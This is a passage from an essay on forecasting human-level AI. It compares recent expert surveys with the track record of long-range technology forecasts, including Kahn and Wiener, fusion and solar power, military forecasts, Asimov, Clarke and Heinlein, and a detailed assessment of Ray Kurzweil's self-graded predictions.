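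The panel's date of 2050 assumes the event happens before 2100, so its overall forecast is later. The median expert gave the event an 80% chance of happening this century and, if it did, a 50% chance of happening by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the last two by 80% gives overall chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

Breadth can't explain the whole difference. Hassabis defines AGI even more broadly, to include physical skill and the highest creativity, yet he expects it about twenty years sooner. The AI Impacts survey's definition also requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, yet its forecast is eight years earlier. The panel evidently expects slower progress than Hassabis does, and it may have been too cautious. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with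 80% success. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic.

In October, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Another 44% expected it within five years, although 52% of the whole group thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, but it suggests that many people now disagree more about what counts as AGI than about the future.

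### From old failures to new ones

Every forecast of human-level AI that has clearly come due, from Simon's to Good's, has failed. This record doesn't show that current forecasts will fail too, because it would look the same in any year before human-level AI arrived, even the year just before. Similarly, every forecast of a computer chess champion that had come due by May 10, 1997, was wrong, and IBM's Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov the next day.

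The long wait is still worth something, and a formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much. If something has not happened in *N* years, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens within the next *n* years is

n / (N + n + 1)

AI became a field of research in 1956, so *N* is 70. The chance of human-level AI by the end of 2029 is then 3/74, or about 4%, and by the end of 2045 it is 19/90, or about 21%. Judged only by the record of failure, Kurzweil's date of 2029 is very unlikely. But the formula ignores progress, so it would give the same answer if the best AI program were still the Logic Theorist. Alexander cites a comparison in which forecasters on Metaculus did clearly better than this rule on 56 questions about AI, though their advantage was smaller than on other subjects.

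Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress, which people who cite their record tend to leave out. The researchers of 2022 were too pessimistic about every milestone that machines had reached by the following summer. Armstrong and Sotala concluded from the 95 predictions they studied that everyone should be much less certain about when AI would come, not that it would come late. A wider range around 2029 includes next year as well as 2060. Alexander warns that people on both sides use the poor quality of forecasts as a reason to move the date in the direction they already preferred.

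The reason Simon went wrong provides a better argument from history. He saw a machine prove theorems, which is hard for people, and inferred that machines would soon do what people find easy. In 2026 machines are proving much harder theorems, and forecasters again infer that the rest will follow. Naam finds signs of the same mistake in OpenAI's data about its own staff. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than the best-known forecasts implied.

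The Logic Theorist could only do logic, while the models that prove theorems today also write software, hold conversations and learn unfamiliar games, so the parallel is not exact. Simon's mistake is a good reason not to treat the Riemann proof as a sign that human-level AI is three years away. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss AI's recent progress on freelance jobs, because those jobs are a sample of the ordinary work that Simon's machines never learned to do.

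## How 20- to 30-year technology forecasts have fared

Human-level AI hasn't happened yet, so the record of forecasts about it is hard to learn from. Many long-range forecasts about computers, weapons, medicine and spaceflight can be checked, because their dates have passed. If such forecasts usually overestimate progress, that is a reason to expect Kurzweil's dates to be too early, but if only those in some fields do, it matters which field the singularity belongs to.

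### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, published *The Year 2000* with his colleague Anthony Wiener. The book listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century, 33 years away.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts after their deadline had passed. The scale ran from 1, for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the experts wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard.

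About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were right, compared with below about 50% in every other field. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the best and worst. The experts gave top marks to cheap worldwide communication (perhaps through "light pipes", now called optical fibers), the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. They gave the lowest marks to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defenses against ballistic missiles. Kahn and Wiener also expected artificial moons that would light large areas at night.

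This score can't show whether Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic about technology as a whole. Every item on their list predicts that something will happen, so the only possible mistake is to expect too much. They underestimated progress by leaving developments out or describing them too modestly. For example, they thought people might carry pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones", but by the end of 2000 the world had more than 700 million mobile subscriptions.

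Kahn and Wiener were certainly too confident in their list of 100 "very likely" innovations. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind it. They added 25 less likely possibilities, which they called even bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning chances between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given each of the main hundred a chance above 83%. He acknowledges that they also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations as anything other than predictions.

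Albright thought the computing forecasts did well because the trends behind them were already visible in 1967. Computers were getting cheaper and more capable, which let more people experiment with them, and their work kept the trend going. This explanation resembles Kurzweil's argument that each generation of tools helps people make the next, but Albright used it to explain why computing was unusual.

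### Fusion reactors and solar panels

Two of the 25 less likely possibilities were "true" artificial intelligence and practical fusion power. Fusion, the process that heats the sun, is now the standard example of a technology that never arrives. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In 1960 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke imagined that, perhaps before the end of the century, huge factories would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* quotes this among Clarke's failures.

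Both men could have pointed to good progress for decades afterwards. A fusion reactor has to keep a gas hot and dense enough for long enough, so physicists measure progress by multiplying the gas's temperature, its density and the time it holds its heat. From the late 1960s to the late 1990s this product doubled about every 1.8 years, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. In 1997 the JET reactor in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, two thirds of the way to breaking even. Anyone who extended the trend would have expected a working reactor within a few years.

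Progress then almost stopped because the next step needed a far larger machine. The governments building that machine, ITER in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to switch it on in 2016, but they now plan to begin research with it in 2034. In December 2022, a laser laboratory in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target hit with 2.05 megajoules of light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant was selling electricity in December 2026.

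Fusion research progressed exponentially for thirty years and came close to its target, but it did not produce a power station. The trend lasted only while physicists could build the next machine in a few years with the money they had.

Solar power grew faster than forecast. In 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world's solar capacity to reach 244 gigawatts by 2030, but capacity passed that level in 2016. Solar panels are small and made by the million, so manufacturers can try an improvement, learn from it and try again within months. Energy technology can therefore advance quickly. The pace seems to depend on how long each round of improvement takes and how much it costs. AI shares features with both fast- and slow-improving technologies. Developers can test a new idea on a small model in days, but their largest data centers cost tens of billions of dollars and need their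 own power stations.

### From 14% right to 76% right

Larger studies have reported very different hit rates, mostly because they used different scoring rules. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues' *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 has a 20-year horizon, so the event had to happen between 2004 and 2016.

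By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so the 14% doesn't cover horizons as long as Vinge's upper limit or Kurzweil's. Of the nine features they examined, only the horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that in a related study for the US Defense Department, forecasters who extended measured trends got the timing right more often than those who relied on opinion. This result favors Kurzweil's method over those of most of his critics.

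Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is the best evidence against a general bias towards overestimating progress. But nobody can calculate how early or late a forecast was until the event happens, so the comparison excludes events that never happened, such as human hibernation.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported a much higher score. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists graded the predictions in their own areas from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76.

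| Kind of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensors and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

Forecasts for the three kinds of technology that mainly handle information had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the four kinds with physical effects. Kott and Perconti calculated that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Albright found the same pattern with different forecasts, graders and decades, and it is the most consistent finding in these studies.

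The difference between 14% and 76% has less to do with skill than with how the studies scored forecasts. Kott and Perconti required only that a technology exist by 2020, as a tested prototype, a product on sale or equipment in experimental use anywhere in the world. If someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain drone in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, they would count the forecast as a success. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the drone appeared eight years before the earliest date they would have accepted.

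Kott and Perconti also dropped predictions that were too vague to grade and removed the forecasters' caveats from the rest. They graded the forecasts two years before the deadline. Some of the forecasters contradicted each other. One expected aircraft with powerful lasers and another expected no laser weapons on aircraft, so the sample could not have scored 100%.

One rare study also tested predictions that something would not happen. In 1981, researchers described 18 possible developments in mental health care. Forecasters expected half of them to happen by 2011, but not the other half. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Random guessing would do that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill, though 18 predictions is a small sample.

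### Three science-fiction writers

Most people remember old forecasters for being spectacularly right or wrong, so a sample of well-known forecasters can be misleading. To avoid that problem, Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research in 2022 to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and graded every prediction it found about technology and its effects.

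Karnofsky gives the results for horizons of thirty years or more:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty, from common knowledge to a leap that no trend supported. On the harder ones, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 and 10, and Heinlein 1 and 16. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983, and Heinlein did worst on space travel.

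Karnofsky concludes that their record "looks ... fine", and that modern forecasts of AI, which take far more work, should do at least as well. He had a stake in the answer, because he was arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. His figures support the weaker claim that thoughtful people can sometimes foresee surprising things fifty years ahead. They are poor evidence about timing, because most of the predictions had no date and Arb gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones.

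Language models may soon make more such studies possible by doing the grading. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a model extract and grade the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions it extracted matched ones in Arb's report, and it gave seven of those the same score as Arb did. The sample is too small to prove much, but a model that takes two minutes to read an article could cover far more forecasters than Arb's staff did in eight weeks.

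### Why these scores are weak

Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies of how past long-range forecasts had fared, to help Open Philanthropy decide how far to trust such forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reported that it was hard to learn much from any of the studies, including those by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti.

Vague wording is one reason long-range forecasts are hard to grade. In 1964 forecasters expected "a central data storage facility with wide access" to be in use sometime between 1971 and 1991. The early internet easily met that deadline if "wide" means thousands of people, but the forecast was decades too early if it means billions. Graders have to choose a meaning when they already know what happened, which may bias their choice.

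Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Their scores usually can't be compared with those of ordinary educated people either, because nobody asked such people the same questions at the time. Muehlhauser paid Fye and colleagues for a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, and found that hard to learn from too.

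Studies that grade only written forecasts also miss the technologies that nobody predicted, so they understate how often forecasters expected too little. Kott and Perconti admit that they didn't look for military technologies that had appeared by 2020 and that nobody had predicted. Clarke thought such surprises were common. He divided inventions into those that people had long imagined, such as flying machines and submarines, and those that nobody had, such as X-rays. Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future* recounts his point that Galileo could have understood a helicopter but not a radar station.

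### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded them himself. He found 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%. The Irish Times later reported in *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss* that his predictions had "been rated 86 per cent accurate", without mentioning who rated them.

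Earlier in 2010 he had given a different tally for the same book, counting 102 of 108 predictions (94%) as correct or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, who had also analyzed the 95 predictions of human-level AI, organized an independent check. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he split the same text into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers rated each statement true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false, and allowed Kurzweil until 2011 for his predictions to come true. They rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers, who did not work in random order, was much harsher, with 30% rated true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

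In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who made more than 3,000 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Kurzweil had made both sets of predictions in the same book, and the twenty-year predictions were much less accurate than the ten-year ones.

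The percentage also depends on what counts as a success:

| Rule | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "true" counts | 27% | 12% |
| "Weakly true" counts as well | 42% | 24% |
| The same, leaving out "cannot decide" | 48% | 26% |
| Kurzweil's own grading | 86% | None |

No reasonable way of counting the volunteers' grades for Kurzweil's 2009 predictions gives a score near 86%. Graders who required every part of a prediction to be right have scored other selections of his forecasts even lower, at 7% to 20%.

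### How to be right about computers in clothing

Much of the gap comes from different readings of ordinary words. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewelry. He marked this correct, and his evidence included a jacket with 18 pockets for carrying gadgets. He also marked correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, counting music players and cameras as computers. He counted the printer on the desk toward his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies.

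In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum, John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, complained about such loopholes. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. He was wrong if he meant this literally. If he meant that phones and other small devices would do computers' work, Rennie wrote, many of his listeners already had such devices in their pockets.

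Kurzweil defended his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye by pointing out that he had never said they would be common. The prediction would have passed Kott and Perconti's test, which required only that a technology exist. But readers of a book about daily life in 2009 would reasonably have expected to see people wearing them.

A forecaster's score also depends on how graders divide the text into predictions. One passage from Kurzweil says that cars use intelligent roads for long-distance travel but that local roads are still mostly conventional. This is false as a single prediction but half right if split in two, because the second part only says that local roads will stay as they were. Splitting can also lower a score. Many of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 depend on lifelike virtual reality, so graders count that one mistake repeatedly.

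Kurzweil counted late predictions as "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a year or two. Critics mocked this, but it is no more generous than the rule that Fye and colleagues used, which allows three years either way on a ten-year forecast. He predicted that the top supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second. IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012, just inside the limit. With the same proportional margin, his 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 would count as a success if such AI arrived at any time from 2020 to 2038. In a film he made about the singularity, a machine fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil reasonably asks whose vision of the future would then have been right, although he would still have lost his bet.

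### Early, late and missing

| Kurzweil's prediction | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion | By 1998 | 1997 |
| People mainly use portable computers | 2009 | Right |
| A supercomputer performs 20 quadrillion calculations a second | 2009 | 2012 |
| People commonly use speech translation on the phone | 2009 | The first popular apps appeared that year; common use took longer |
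| Three-dimensional chips are common | 2009 | Rare then, but stacked memory is now standard in AI chips |
| Cars drive themselves on long-distance roads | 2009 | Driverless taxis opened to the public in 2020, on local streets |
| Databases record nearly every move people make | 2019 | Largely right |
| Carbon nanotubes are a common material for computer circuits | 2019 | Not yet |
| Three-dimensional calls make people seem physically present | 2019 | Not yet |
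| Virtual reality includes a convincing sense of touch all over the body | 2019 | Not yet |

Some of Kurzweil's record fits the expectation that he would be right about hardware and wrong about how quickly people adopt it. He predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. That did not happen until 2020, and then only for part of the year, when the COVID-19 pandemic made people use technology they had owned for years.

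But several of Kurzweil's worst misses are in hardware. Nobody sells computers built from nanotubes, and a convincing full-body touch suit doesn't exist, so buyers can't have rejected it. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results in 2020 thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation had become good only in the previous few years, and few people in 1999 would have expected neural networks to be widely used.

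Whether a prediction concerned information or physical things better explains how it fared. Kurzweil did well on what computers would calculate, store and send, and badly on devices that surround, move or repair the body. Medicine was among his worst subjects. He wrote in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. In the United States it rose by less than two years over the whole decade. He also expected that by 2009 falling prices would have spread from computers to nearly everything else and the economy would still be expanding, but the world economy was in recession that year. The New Atlantis cited this prediction from a review in *Forbes* that found most of his predictions for 2009 wrong.

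Ray Kurzweil's admirers sometimes say that he is right about everything except the date. If his forecasts run ten years late, human-level AI would arrive in 2039 instead of 2029. If progress takes twice as long as he expects, the 30 years he allowed in 1999 become 60, and the date moves to 2059. Neither correction fits the forecasts in the table. The chess milestone came early, the supercomputer took 13 years instead of 10, and the nanotube forecast may never come true.

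Like Kurzweil, another forecaster has graded his own predictions generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, he rates 66% of his predictions from the 1990s as correct and 22% as essentially correct. Self-grading hides errors that a forecaster could learn from. Kurzweil's rating of 86% for himself is therefore a worse sign than the volunteers' rating of 42%, which is respectable for detailed predictions ten years ahead.

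### When the doubters were wrong

People who expected too little progress have made mistakes just as large. In October 1903 *The New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew that December. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later. In the early 1980s consultants told the telephone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 mobile phone users in the United States by 2000, but there were more than 100 million.

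Kurzweil made his best-known successful prediction amid similar doubts. In 1990 he predicted that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases early in the next century. Three years earlier, as IEEE Spectrum recounts, *The New York Times* had reported that the vision of Americans reading news, paying bills and booking flights from home computers "has proved illusory". The services of the time were expensive and awkward, and the newspaper took their failure as evidence that the idea was wrong. Within fifteen years most American adults were online. The French were already using almost three million terminals for such things in 1987, so the prediction was less original than Kurzweil's admirers believe, but he was right about an idea that well-informed people had dismissed.

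Asimov made some good guesses, but he also wrote a story in which nobody would ever climb Mount Everest. According to the Big Issue, the story appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

Rutherford and the newspapers judged a technology by its latest disappointing version and missed the change that was about to make it work. Critics who cite the chatbots of a few years ago risk doing the same. But the earlier mistakes are famous because they are embarrassing, so they don't show how often doubters are wrong. Nobody has collected a few hundred old predictions that something would *not* happen and graded them as Armstrong graded Kurzweil's predictions. Most would probably be right, since most imaginable inventions never appear.

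### From a hit rate to a single event

These scores combine very different kinds of predictions, so they don't give the odds of a singularity. Kurzweil was right about 24% of the time at twenty years, but the predictions behind that figure include the persistence of poverty, which the volunteers rated the most accurate of his predictions about 2019. Giving his longer forecasts a chance of 24% or less would treat the singularity as a random draw from that list.

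A hit rate means little unless we know how likely the predicted events were anyway. For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told graders to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. Two forecasters who are each right half the time can differ greatly in usefulness. If one predicts only events that informed people already give a 50% chance, her forecasts add nothing. A forecaster who predicts events they give only a 5% chance is much more useful, because his forecasts raise that probability to 50%.

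We don't know how likely informed people in 1999 would have thought Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were. If they would have given them an average chance of 5%, his score of 24% is impressive, but if they would have said 40%, readers would have done better to ignore him. A reader who commented on Armstrong's results for 2009 remembered reading the book in high school and marking agreement or disagreement with each prediction in the margins. A few hundred copies with notes like that would be more useful than grading the predictions again.

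The scores by field are more useful, but the singularity doesn't fall within a single field. Human-level AI mostly involves processing information, where forecasters have been right most often. Kurzweil's merger of people with machines needs implants, surgery and a lot of biology, where forecasters have been right less than half the time. Even the good scores in computing come mainly from forecasts that a visible trend would continue, such as cheaper communication or better sensors. In 1999 or 2005, a machine that could do all human intellectual work was not the next step in any such trend. Kahn and Wiener listed it among their less likely possibilities, though they were overconfident about almost everything else.
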